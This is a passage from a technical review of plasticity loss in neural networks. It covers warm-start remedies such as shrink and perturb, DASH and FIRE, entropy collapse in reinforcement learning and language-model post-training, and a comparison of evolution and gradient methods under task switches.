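where λ is a number between 0 and 1 and p is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With λ = 1 and no noise, this is an ordinary warm start, and with λ = 0 it is a fresh start. In practice, Ash and Adams take the noise from a scaled-down, randomly initialised network, because different layers need different amounts.

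Shrinking the weights preserves most predictions because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor λ multiplies its output by the same factor: max(0, λz) = λ·max(0, z). In a ReLU network with L layers and no offsets or normalisation, multiplying every weight by λ therefore multiplies every class score by λᴸ. The highest-scoring class stays the same, but the network's predictions become less confident.

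Suppose a three-layer network of this kind chooses between two classes. The correct class leads by 8 points on an old image and trails by 8 points on a new one. Shrinking with λ = 0.5 multiplies all scores by 0.5³, or one eighth. The table shows the size of the loss gradient with respect to the difference between the two scores.

| Image | Lead before | Gradient before | Lead after | Gradient after |
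|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, classified correctly | 8 | 0.0003 | 1 | 0.27 |
| New, classified wrongly | −8 | 0.9997 | −1 | 0.73 |

The network still gets the first image right and the second wrong. But the new image's gradient is now only 2.7 times as large as the old one's, down from about 3,000 times. The noise then moves each weight slightly. With σ = 0.01, a weight that started at 0.4 would usually end up between 0.18 and 0.22.

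Real networks have bias terms and normalisation layers, so shrinking the weights does not preserve their predictions exactly. However, a ResNet with batch normalisation lost accuracy only under extreme shrinking, and a fully connected network with bias terms lost accuracy only when λ was below 0.6.

With λ = 0.6 and a noise scale of 0.01, shrink and perturb matched the accuracy of a fresh start on CIFAR-10 images arriving 1,000 at a time, and trained much faster. Smaller values of λ gave higher accuracy than a fresh start, but training took longer as λ decreased. Noise alone worked poorly. At a standard deviation of 0.01, it raised a warm-started network's accuracy to 54.4%, below the fresh start's 55.2%, and training took 165 minutes.

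Unequal gradients are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Shrinking only the last layer also makes a network less confident, which should increase the gradients from old images. Ash and Adams tried this, but the networks did no better than ordinary warm starts.

### Memorised detail

Shin and colleagues propose that warm-started networks memorise individual images instead of learning general features. Their model of training divides each image into features, which recur across a class, and noise, which is unique to that image. For example, a cat's face is a feature, and the particular grass behind the cat is noise.

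In this model, the network learns the most common remaining feature first. It can learn a feature only if the feature appears in at least γ images that the network does not yet classify well. Once no feature is common enough, the network memorises the noise in the remaining images. Images that it has learned or memorised no longer produce a gradient.

Suppose γ is 50 and the first batch of data contains 30 images that the network can't classify with the features it has learned but could with one more. Because 30 is less than γ, the network memorises them instead of learning the feature. A second batch adds 30 more images that need the same feature. The first 30 no longer produce a gradient, so a warm-started network has only the new 30 to learn from and memorises those too. A network trained from scratch on both batches has all 60, which is enough to learn the feature.

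Shin and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, a warm start is never more accurate than a fresh start and becomes less accurate after enough batches. A warm start always needs less training, measured by the number of images that still produce a gradient at the start of each round. An ideal method would keep the learned features and discard the memorised noise. It would be as accurate as a fresh start, and would need less training than a fresh start but more than a warm start.

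The proof depends heavily on the assumption that images already learned have no further influence. In real training, the gradients from these images become small but not zero, as in the example above. But the assumption links the two explanations, because the weak gradients from old images prevent the network from combining old and new examples of a rare feature.

#### Shrinking some weights more than others

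DASH, short for direction-aware shrinking, tries to approximate the ideal method. Before training on new data, it compares each unit's incoming weights with the direction in which gradient descent would now move them. It then multiplies the weights by the cosine similarity between the two or by a minimum λ, whichever is larger. With λ = 0.05, a similarity of 0.9 shrinks the weights to 90% of their size, and a similarity of −0.2 shrinks them to 5%. The reasoning is that features recur in the new data, so the weights that detect them should still align with the direction of descent.

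Shin and colleagues divided each dataset into 50 parts, added one part at a time, and trained until the network classified 99.9% of its training images correctly. The table shows the results after the last part was added, for a ResNet trained with SGD. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Dataset and measure | Fresh start | Warm start | Shrink and perturb | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
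| Tiny ImageNet, accuracy (%) | 25.7 | 9.6 | 34.3 | 46.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, steps in last round | 30,237 | 3,388 | 13,815 | 8,341 |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy (%) | 35.5 | 25.1 | 50.1 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-100, steps in last round | 10,557 | 1,173 | 4,926 | 3,519 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | 67.3 | 63.5 | 81.3 | 84.1 |
| CIFAR-10, steps in last round | 5,161 | 1,173 | 5,395 | 6,490 |

On Tiny ImageNet, the plain warm start needed a ninth of the steps of a fresh start but reached well under half its accuracy. DASH was the most accurate method on all three datasets, though on CIFAR-10 it took more steps than a fresh start. It was also much more accurate than the fresh start, whereas the theory predicts that even the ideal method would only match it. Shin and colleagues suggest this is because a real network can strengthen features it has already learned, which their all-or-nothing model of learning leaves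 out.

The advantage was smaller in other networks. In a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, all four methods finished within about a point of one another. In VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, shrink and perturb did worse than a fresh start on Tiny ImageNet (36.6% versus 40.3%), while DASH reached 44.3%.

### The gap under standard regularisation

Ash and Adams's experiments and the main DASH experiments left out several techniques that practitioners normally use, including data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) and a learning rate that falls during training. Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, trained more than 15,000 image classifiers to find out how much re-initialisation adds to such techniques.

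Zaidi and colleagues applied shrink and perturb several times during training on a fixed dataset, with the same total number of steps as ordinary training. Without other regularisation, this raised a ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.8% to 88.8%. With carefully tuned augmentation, weight decay and a falling learning rate, ordinary training reached 95.0% and shrink and perturb 94.7%. This suggests that some of the method's success in the earlier tests came from general regularisation and had little to do with warm-starting. They point out that weight decay and repeated shrinking both keep the weights small.

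They then repeated the warm-start test with data arriving in five parts. Without regularisation, the warm-started network did much worse than the fresh one, as in the original study. With full regularisation, a warm start, a fresh start and shrink and perturb all reached about the same accuracy. DASH also no longer outperformed the fresh start when Shin and colleagues used a modern training recipe, although it came close without extra tuning.

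Regularisation was less effective in the harder tests by Lee and colleagues. They first trained networks on a tenth of the data with half the labels randomised, and then on the complete, correctly labelled dataset. Smaller first datasets and more random labels both lowered the final accuracy. L2 regularisation and augmentation helped but left a gap, and adding shrink and perturb narrowed it further. Full regularisation may therefore be enough when the early data are a fair sample of the later data, but not when they are scarce and misleading.

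Label errors also affect how much re-initialisation helps on a fixed dataset. When Zaidi and colleagues gave 40% of Tiny ImageNet's training images random labels, shrink and perturb improved accuracy by more than 15 points, even with full regularisation. This version of shrink and perturb also trained the network at each stage partly to imitate the network from the previous stage. The researchers suspect that periodic re-initialisation helps because networks tend to learn correct labels first and memorise wrong ones later.

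### A fast network and a slow one

Shrink and perturb has a practical drawback, which is that accuracy can drop suddenly each time it changes the weights. Lee and colleagues avoid these drops with a pair of networks called Hare and Tortoise. The fast network, with weights h, learns by ordinary gradient descent. After each step, the slow network's weights t move slightly towards it:

t ← μt + (1 − μ)h.

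At regular intervals, the method copies t into h, so the fast network restarts from the slow one. The slow network makes the predictions.

With μ = 0.999, the value in their image experiments, the slow network filters out brief changes. If a weight in the fast network jumps from 0 to 1 for ten steps, then returns to 0, the slow weight rises only to about 0.01. If the fast weight stays at 1, the slow weight reaches 0.63 after 1,000 steps. Restarting from the slow weights therefore discards brief recent changes but keeps what the fast network has learned consistently.

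When training started from the small, mislabelled datasets described above, Hare and Tortoise did better than a fresh start on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet and on CIFAR-100 with a small vision transformer. Shrink and perturb worked better on Tiny ImageNet with VGG-16, where the gap was larger. When the network could keep only 5,000 earlier examples, Hare and Tortoise came closer to the re-initialisation methods on Tiny ImageNet, as we would expect if resetting loses information the network cannot relearn.

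Other methods try to leave the old solution while keeping what the network has learned. *Step Out and Seek Around* (Shen, Yin and colleagues, 2024) moves the network away from its old convergence point and uses the earlier model to guide further training. On ImageNet, this improved accuracy by up to 8.39% over a plain warm start.

### Changing the learning rate or the shape of the weights

If warm-started networks generalise worse because they stay too close to their old features, larger training steps should help. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, raised the learning rate again when new data arrived. They also held the size of the weights constant, since large weights reduce the effect of each step in networks with normalisation layers. They trained on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs and then on all of it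 for another 70. The final accuracy was the same for all three starting fractions.

Raising the learning rate without controlling the weights was less effective, and the network's features changed less in the second round. The share of dead units did not predict the size of the gap. These results support the view that warm-started networks generalise poorly because they fit new data without changing their old features enough. The experiment does not show that the method saves time, because every network trained for the same number of epochs on the full dataset. Ash and Adams had also closed the gap with other learning rates, but only by losing the time saved.

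Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, instead change the weights once, before training on the new data. FIRE replaces each weight matrix W with the nearest matrix whose columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another:

W ← W(WᵀW)^(−1/2).

This keeps the directions in which the layer transforms its inputs and sets all its singular values to 1, the value that Rosseau and colleagues' penalty pushes them towards. Computing this approximately adds less than 1% to training time.

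After a first round of training on 10% of the data, FIRE was the best method tested on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet and on Tiny ImageNet with VGG-16, but DASH did better on CIFAR-100 with a vision transformer. Learning was slower with a penalty that pushed the weights towards the same shape throughout training than when the weights were changed once.

The best remedy also depends on the size of the network. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) repeats the half-then-all experiment. L2 penalties made most small networks more accurate than a fresh start did, but they did not help VGG-16. Shrink and perturb worked well in VGG-16 but improved the smaller networks only marginally. *Meta-learning accelerates detector design optimization* (2026) compares plain warm starts with shrink and perturb on growing datasets, and the better choice varied with the task.

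Shrinking can help even when the network grows. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) uses the weights of a small language model to start a larger one, shrinking the inherited weights and adding noise to activate the new ones. Shrinking the inherited weights to between 20% and 40% of their original size (λ between 0.2 and 0.4) typically worked best.

### Added data and changed tasks

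The main experiments by Ash and Adams and by Shin and colleagues added new data but kept the task the same. The old images remained in the training set with the same correct labels. A change in the environment can make old answers wrong, so the generalisation gap does not by itself show that a warm start would do badly after such a change.

Under the memorisation theory, a changed task could sometimes cause less harm. If the labels change, images that the network has memorised produce large gradients again, so the network gets another chance to learn their features. Shin and colleagues cite an experiment by Igl and colleagues in which networks first trained on random labels later generalised better than networks first trained on a small, correctly labelled subset. However, Lee and colleagues found that more wrong labels in the first round lowered the final accuracy.

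Ash and Adams also trained a ResNet on one image dataset and then on varying fractions of another. The warm start often helped when the second dataset was small, but a fresh start frequently became better as it grew. For some pairs of dissimilar datasets, a fresh start was better at every size. They could not predict the size at which a fresh start would become better, but shrink and perturb did at least as well as the better of the warm and fresh starts.

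Starting again from scratch can hurt a language model's performance much more. Han and colleagues trained a small GPT model on Wikipedia text and then on a mixture of that text and a broader web collection. Continuing from the old weights gave better results than a full reset, which suggests that those weights contained useful knowledge, although longer training on the first dataset reduced the benefit. FIRE did better than either, so the unchanged old weights were not the best starting point for further training.

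If the old data are no longer available, forgetting becomes a separate problem. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) repeatedly updated a compressed memory that a language model used to answer questions about patient records. Without old training data mixed in, thirteen updates gave no measurable benefit over never updating the memory. Mixing in half of the old data kept accuracy within ten points of a fresh rebuild and used about half the compute. Ten points was the smallest difference the test could detect, so it could have missed a gap as large as the one Ash and Adams found on CIFAR-10.

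## Reinforcement learners that stop trying alternatives

A reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data by acting, so what it can learn depends on what it already tends to do. If training on the old task made it nearly certain of its choices, it will rarely take the action that is best after the environment changes, and it will get little evidence that anything better exists. An image classifier, by contrast, receives the correct label for every training image, however confident it is in a wrong one.

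The agent's policy π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in situation, or state, s. Training tries to raise the expected return, which is the total reward the agent collects, usually with later rewards discounted. Policy entropy measures how widely the agent spreads its choices in a state:

H = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s).

If an agent is equally likely to take either of two actions, the entropy of its policy, H, is ln 2, or 0.69. If it takes one of them 99.9% of the time, H is 0.008. Researchers use the term "entropy collapse" for a fall in H towards zero during training.

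### A two-action example

An agent has learned to choose action A, but the environment changes and the reward is now 1 for action B and 0 for A. The policy is a softmax, which gives each action an adjustable score, or logit, and sets the probability of B to

p = e^(θ_B) / (e^(θ_A) + e^(θ_B)).

The expected reward is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p. Its slope is p(1 − p) with respect to θ_B and −p(1 − p) with respect to θ_A. Policy gradient moves each logit along its slope, so at unit learning rate the gap θ_B − θ_A grows at a rate of 2p(1 − p). Each unit of growth in the gap raises p by p(1 − p), which gives

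dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)².

The time needed to reach p = 0.9 from a starting value p₀ is the integral of 1/(2p²(1 − p)²) from p₀ to 0.9. This equals ½[F(0.9) − F(p₀)], where F(p) = 2 ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/(1 − p) − 1/p.

If a teacher instead told the agent that B was correct, as in supervised learning with log loss, the equation would be dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)². The two equations differ only by a factor of p, how often the agent tries B.

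| Starting probability of B | Policy entropy | Time to p = 0.9, policy gradient | Time to p = 0.9, correct answer given | Chance that 100 trials contain no B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 6.6 | 5.1 | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.056 | 61 | 7.9 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 513 | 9.1 | 90% |

Under policy gradient, an agent that starts out choosing A with 99.9% probability takes 77 times as long to switch to the alternative as one that starts with no preference. It takes 513 time units, 452 of which are spent raising p, the probability of choosing the alternative, from 0.001 to 0.01. When the starting probability p₀ is small, the total time is roughly 1/(2p₀), so a p₀ ten times smaller makes the delay about ten times longer.

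This slowdown can occur without damage to the network, which distinguishes it from loss of plasticity. The policy has only two parameters and no hidden units that could die. Starting from p = 0.001 instead of 0.5 multiplies the learning time by 77 under policy gradient, but less than doubles it when the learner is given the correct answer.

The times above also assume exact gradients, but a real agent estimates them from trials. At p = 0.001, about 90% of 100-trial batches contain no B. Every trial in those batches gets a reward of 0, so the estimated gradient is zero, as it is for an evolution strategy whose perturbed copies all score the same. Most algorithms subtract the average reward, so their estimate is also zero if A still gives a reward of 0.5.

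### Traps with three or more actions

With more actions, the policy can also move towards the wrong one. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, study three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Under exact policy gradient, each action's logit grows at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. The average starts at 0.149, so the best action's logit grows at 0.0085 and the second-best action's at 0.038. The policy therefore shifts towards the second-best action, from which switching to the best would add only 0.1 to the reward, and needs over 7,000 iterations to escape.

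Once the policy almost always chooses the second-best action, bad actions make escape harder. They lower the average reward, so the second-best action earns more than average and its logit rises further. With these rewards, the best action becomes more likely relative to the second-best only if it is at least four times as likely as the worst. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports an earlier simulation in which a bad starting policy stayed near a suboptimal choice for about 8 million iterations.

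Mei and Osband's remedy weights each action's update by a function of its advantage multiplied by its surprisal, −ln π(a), so that rare bad actions have hardly any influence. For the limiting version, which ignores all actions with below-average reward, they prove that the time to leave such a trap grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio. They also give a counterexample in which states share parameters and the method gets stuck. Reweighting cannot help when a batch contains no trial of the better action. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) instead uses noise in the rewards to push a nearly certain policy back towards uncertainty.

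### The primacy bias

An agent can also fail to learn from good evidence it already has. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that overfit their first experiences and then make little use of later ones. These agents trained repeatedly on past experience stored in a replay buffer.

In one test, a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 data points, trained on them 100,000 times and then resumed normal training, but it had not recovered after almost a million new steps. In another, an agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly. When Nikishin and colleagues gave its replay buffer to a newly initialised agent, that agent learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. The first agent had therefore collected adequate data but failed to learn from it, which is closer to loss of plasticity than to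 the two-action example.

"The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning" proposes periodically reinitialising some or all of the network while keeping the buffer of past experience. On 26 Atari games, resetting only the final layer of an algorithm called SPR raised its typical score from 0.380 to 0.478. On simulated control tasks, resets raised the scores of two other algorithms from 501 to 656 and from 569 to 762. Performance dropped after each reset but recovered within a few thousand steps in the paper's example. Emptying the buffer as well badly hurt performance, since the new layers then had nothing to learn from. The tasks never changed, so these experiments show that early over-commitment can do harm even in a fixed environment.

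### Agents that learn only from current data

On-policy algorithms such as PPO learn only from experience collected by the current policy. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained PPO agents for ten rounds on small mazes where blue jewels earned a point and red jewels lost one. Each round had 100 mazes, and they compared an agent that kept its weights between rounds with one that restarted from random weights each round.

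The mazes changed between rounds in three ways. When the positions of the inputs were shuffled, or 100 new mazes replaced the old ones, the warm-started agent did worse in later rounds than the restarted one. The result with replaced mazes is surprising because the new mazes came from the same distribution as the old, so earlier training should have helped. When new mazes were added to the old ones, the warm start helped somewhat in training, but the agent generalised worse to unseen mazes.

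The decline occurred even though PPO had a constant entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. Agents with larger weights and more dead units tended to decline more. Resetting the final layer failed under all three kinds of change, although it had worked for Nikishin and colleagues on Atari. Part of the difference may be that PPO has no replay buffer from which to retrain the layer. Combining layer normalisation with a continuous form of shrink and perturb, which is applied after every gradient step, gave the best results.

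Juliani and Ash also tested *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Agents with such a bonus scored higher when the researchers also protected their plasticity. The agents therefore needed both encouragement to explore and the ability to learn from what they found.

### Shrinking action noise in robots

Robots usually choose continuous actions, such as the torque at a joint. The policy network outputs a mean action, and the agent adds Gaussian noise of size σ. Training normally adjusts σ and often shrinks it. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of PPO's apparent loss of plasticity comes from this shrinking noise.

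They reused Dohare and colleagues' simulated ant on a floor with changing friction, with 100 random seeds. Standard PPO's σ collapsed along with its reward, while methods that prevented the decline also kept σ higher. They then trained standard PPO with σ forced to follow the values recorded from agents with a tuned optimiser and an L2 penalty, and it earned the same rewards as those agents. The two still performed equally well when the noise was removed from the final policies, while continual backpropagation, which had looked best in the original study, earned 20% less.

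Small noise does harm by narrowing the range of actions the agent tries and by making the loss surface steeper. When σ is halved, a given shift in the mean action covers twice as many standard deviations, so the curvature of the loss roughly quadruples and a previously safe learning rate can become unstable. Grieco and colleagues proved bounds of this kind and found matching rates in a simulated robot arm. When they let σ shrink on the ant but reduced the learning rate in proportion to σ², the collapse disappeared. But the reward stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods, so stable training had not restored the ability to adapt.

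Another experiment locked one joint of a trained robot arm to change its task. In simulation, resetting σ to its initial value of 1 let the arm solve the altered task within 100 training iterations. On a physical arm, the policy trained with the reset scored 0.045 on average over 50 target positions, while policies trained with entropy bonuses of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 scored between −0.013 and −0.009. The physical test used only one training run per method.

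Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ alone can fully explain why the repairs work on this benchmark. This conclusion cannot apply to the image classifiers in earlier sections, which lost plasticity without choosing any actions, but it means that a falling reward in the ant experiment is weak evidence that the network is damaged.

### How much exploration to restore after a change

An entropy bonus adds τH to the expected reward, where τ sets the bonus's weight. In the two-action example, suppose A gave a reward of 1 and B gave 0 before the change. A policy fully trained with this bonus would still choose B with probability 1/(1 + e^(1/τ)), which is 0.0067 for τ = 0.2 but only 0.000045 for τ = 0.1. After the rewards swap, plain policy gradient takes 86 time units to reach p = 0.9 from the first probability and about 11,000 from the second. Halving τ makes adaptation more than a hundred times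 slower, while the larger τ reduces the reward on the old task by less than 1%.

A fixed bonus that suits one period may be too small after a large change and wasteful when nothing changes. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, derive a bound in which each period costs the agent

C₁ξ/λ + C₂λ,

where λ is the entropy weight, ξ is the distance the optimal policy has moved, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term is the cost of adapting too slowly and the second is the cost of acting too randomly. The sum is smallest when λ = √(C₁ξ/C₂), so a change four times as large calls for twice the entropy weight.

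Since the agent cannot observe ξ, the method raises λ when the agent's errors in predicting future reward grow. The tests covered 12 tasks and four algorithms. For SAC, which already adjusted its entropy weight automatically, the method reduced the average share of all training steps spent returning to previous performance after abrupt changes from 13.96% to 7.74%. For PPO, the average fell from 12.12% to 8.43%.

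Faster recovery did not always reduce the total loss. For PPO on one group of simulated robots, the share of performance lost to abrupt changes rose from 25% to 27%. Like the trigger for hypermutation, the method misses a better option that appears while the rewards from the old ones stay the same.

### Falling entropy in language models

A language model's policy is its probability distribution over the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers often train reasoning models by sampling several answers to a problem, checking them automatically and making the tokens of successful answers more likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If all the answers fail, as in the batch with no B, the comparison gives no direction for improvement.

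Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy consistently dropped sharply early in training unless they intervened, and that performance then stopped improving. They fitted performance R to entropy H with the equation

R = −a·e^H + b,

where a and b are constants for a given setting. As H falls from 0.5 to 0, performance rises by about 0.65a and then reaches its ceiling, b − a. The model gains accuracy by giving up variety until it has none left.

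*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy gradient to explain why reinforcement learners stop trying alternatives. Rewarding a token that is already likely concentrates the distribution and lowers its entropy, while rewarding an unlikely token spreads it out. A competent model's likely tokens are usually the successful ones, so entropy falls on average. After the task changes, the successful tokens may be unlikely ones. Rewarding them would raise entropy again, but the model has to sample them first.

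A model can lose most of its entropy before it has finished learning. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps as it stopped exploring. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes research agents that settled into a narrow set of behaviours while their reward was still below what they could reach. Resuming training from a saved checkpoint with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate raised their reward to a new plateau.

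The loss of variety also spreads to other tasks. *Omni-Thinker* (2025) measured entropy on several kinds of task after training on each. Training on mathematics or coding lowered entropy on all of them, while training on creative writing raised it. A model can therefore have little variety when it starts a new task, even if it has never trained on anything similar.

### Starting from a heavily fine-tuned model

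Before reinforcement learning, developers usually fine-tune the model on example answers. Researchers measure how this affects variety with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose model A solves each of two problems 30% of the time, while model B always solves the first and never the second. Model B has the higher average pass@1, 50% against 30%. With 32 samples, however, model A almost certainly solves both problems, while model B still solves only one. Reinforcement learning can improve model A on both problems, but model B produces no correct answers to the second problem that could be reinforced.

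Several papers find this kind of narrowing. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites studies in which variety fell during reinforcement learning and even during the fine-tuning that came before it. *SED-SFT* (2026) argues that this loss of variety during fine-tuning severely limits later exploration. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), high scores after fine-tuning did not reliably predict good results after reinforcement learning, partly because training on simple or uniform examples can inflate the fine-tuning scores.

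*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared moderately fine-tuned models with over-trained ones, whose predictions were over-confident. The over-trained models had much larger gradients during reinforcement learning, yet their weights moved less and their rewards improved less. The two-action example does not predict large gradients, so too little exploration is probably not the whole problem. The paper interprets the result as reduced plasticity.

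Changing how a model is fine-tuned can preserve more variety. The method in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) skips tokens that the model is very uncertain about or that would move it far from its existing behaviour. After fine-tuning on 3,000 problems, models trained this way generally had higher pass@1 and pass@32 than models trained with the alternatives, and they were still ahead after reinforcement learning on another 43,000 problems.

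Reinforcement learning can narrow the model further by itself. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that sampling from the current policy disproportionately reinforces solutions to problems the model could already solve, and that learning these makes it worse at others, so the number of problems it can solve at all shrinks.

### Changing the clipping rule

PPO and GRPO limit how far a token's probability can move before the model collects new data. With the common limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.001 can rise to about 0.0012 in one round and needs at least 35 rounds to reach 0.5. A variant called DAPO keeps the lower limit at 20% but raises the upper limit to 28%, which reduces the minimum to 26 rounds. Petrenko and colleagues found that raising the upper limit stabilised entropy, and that rounding probabilities to 16 bits has the opposite effect because unlikely tokens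 then reach the limit too soon.

Cui and colleagues instead restrict the tokens that lower entropy most, which have both high probability and high advantage. Clip-Cov limits updates on these tokens, and KL-Cov adds a penalty when their probabilities move away from those under the previous policy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running these methods, reports accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and on MATH-500, an easier set of problems. "Clip-higher" is the raised upper limit, and model sizes are in billions of parameters.

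| Method | AIME 2025, 7B model (%) | AIME 2025, 32B model (%) | MATH-500, 32B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 9.6 | 16.2 | 84.2 |
| Clip-higher | 11.5 | 22.3 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 15.8 | 22.7 | 87.0 |
| KL-Cov | 12.9 | 30.8 | 84.6 |

All three methods helped on the harder problems, where the model's first approach is more likely to fail. On the easier ones, Clip-higher lost seven points and KL-Cov gained almost nothing.

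These scores come from a single round of training. Petrenko and colleagues' entropy-preserving methods also produced models that remained trainable when moved to a new environment, which is more relevant to a change of task. They also found that average entropy over training predicted accuracy better than entropy at the end, which suggests that a burst of randomness late in training is a poor substitute for trying alternatives throughout. However, this is a correlation between runs that also differed in other ways. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the variety of the training data affects entropy too, so the data can be adjusted as well as the algorithm.

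### Resetting the reference policy

Many training methods penalise the model for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model at the start of training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much their distributions differ. Under this penalty, the best policy's probability for each action is the reference probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

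In the two-action example with β = 0.2, if the reference policy chooses B with probability 0.001, the new policy can choose B with a probability of at most 0.13, however long it trains. If the developer then makes this new policy the reference, the limit rises to 0.96. An old solution can therefore restrict the search through the objective as well as the starting weights.

Long training runs use such resets. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the ProRL method introduced them because standard training stalled after a few hundred steps, when the penalty began to dominate the objective. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) resets the reference and the optimiser's averages together when scores fall or progress stops. It reports that this restored stability and allowed further improvement.

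In the two-action example, halving β would permit the same final policy as one reset. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared repeated resets with shrinking β at the matching rate in training on human preferences. Shrinking β helped, but resets worked better. The paper attributes the resets' advantage to the updated reference keeping the model where its learned reward measure is still accurate.

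Resetting the reference does not by itself make the policy try more actions. If the policy has already collapsed, the reset anchors later training to the collapsed version, whereas the original reference might have pulled it back towards more varied actions.

### When only the old policy finds any reward

The value of a starting policy depends on how much probability it gives to the behaviour that now earns reward. In the two-action example, a random policy starts at p = 0.5, so a fresh start looks attractive. Language models choose long sequences from a large vocabulary, where a random policy has maximum entropy but almost no chance of success. With a vocabulary of 50,000, its chance of producing a 14-token target sentence is less than one in 10⁶⁵. A pretrained model may give the rewarded behaviour far more probability than a random policy does.

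Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by rewarding models for producing a particular 14-word film quotation. One model, which started with a probability of about 3.5%, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned the task. A smaller model, which started at about 0.5%, failed entirely. To separate the effect of starting probability from other differences between the models, they fine-tuned some copies to make the quotation more likely and others to suppress it. The copies trained to make it more likely learned the task quickly, while those trained to suppress it never did.

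Earlier fine-tuning can therefore help or hurt, depending on which behaviour it makes more likely. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) uses it to create a better starting point for reinforcement learning. It first trains the model on solutions that mix the model's own reasoning with an expert's, so that the model earns some reward on problems it could never solve before.

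Partial credit can reduce the dependence on the starting policy. Clay and colleagues found that models could learn behaviour they had almost no chance of producing at first if the reward reflected how close each attempt came to the target. They could measure progress accurately because they had a single known target, which is seldom possible for a new task. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, had less success on a task that required finding paths through a graph. Methods that used denser rewards, encouraged diversity or assigned credit more precisely all failed if the model never produced a correct answer at the start. Adding easier problems to the training set worked without changing the algorithm.

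Higher entropy is not always an improvement either. Clay and colleagues found that training a model with random rewards on a broad range of prompts raised its entropy and made it less capable. After a change, a useful policy has to try alternatives without losing the skills that make some of them succeed. In the two-action example, a full restart gets the policy to try alternatives again, but for the film quotation it would leave the policy with no realistic chance of finding the reward.

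## Evolution and gradient learning compared at task switches

Nisioti and colleagues compared how evolution and gradient learning cope with change by training both kinds of learner on the same changing tasks for the same number of simulated steps.

The experiments compared an evolution strategy (ES) and a genetic algorithm (GA) with PPO and four PPO variants. ReDo-PPO resets dormant units, TRAC-PPO pulls the weights back towards their initial values, and C-CHAIN penalises updates that change the policy in situations outside the current training batch. PBT-PPO trains a population of up to eight PPO agents and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best.

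The tasks included balancing a pole (CartPole), swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot), driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), finding a goal in a room (MiniGrid), running with a simulated robot (HalfCheetah) and solving physics puzzles (Kinetix). A task switch added a fixed offset to the agent's observations, altered the physics or layout, or reversed the actions, so that the output for "left" now meant "right". The experiments covered eighteen settings with twenty tasks per run, and no method received a signal when the task changed.

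Learning accuracy is the average return on each task at the end of training on it. Forgetting is how much of that return the agent later loses, measured at the end of the run or, when two tasks alternate, at the next switch. The balance is learning accuracy minus forgetting, which is roughly the return the agent retains. For example, an agent that reaches 0.9 on each task and later loses 0.6 has a balance of 0.3.

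The researchers scored each population by its mean network, which averages the weights of all its members. This gives every method a single agent to test and avoids the bias of picking the highest of many noisy scores.

### Learning and retention

The GA had the highest learning accuracy in ten of the eighteen settings, but it forgot more than the ES in all of them. In eight settings, the ES had the best balance and was significantly ahead of every gradient method. No gradient method had a comparable lead over evolution in any setting.

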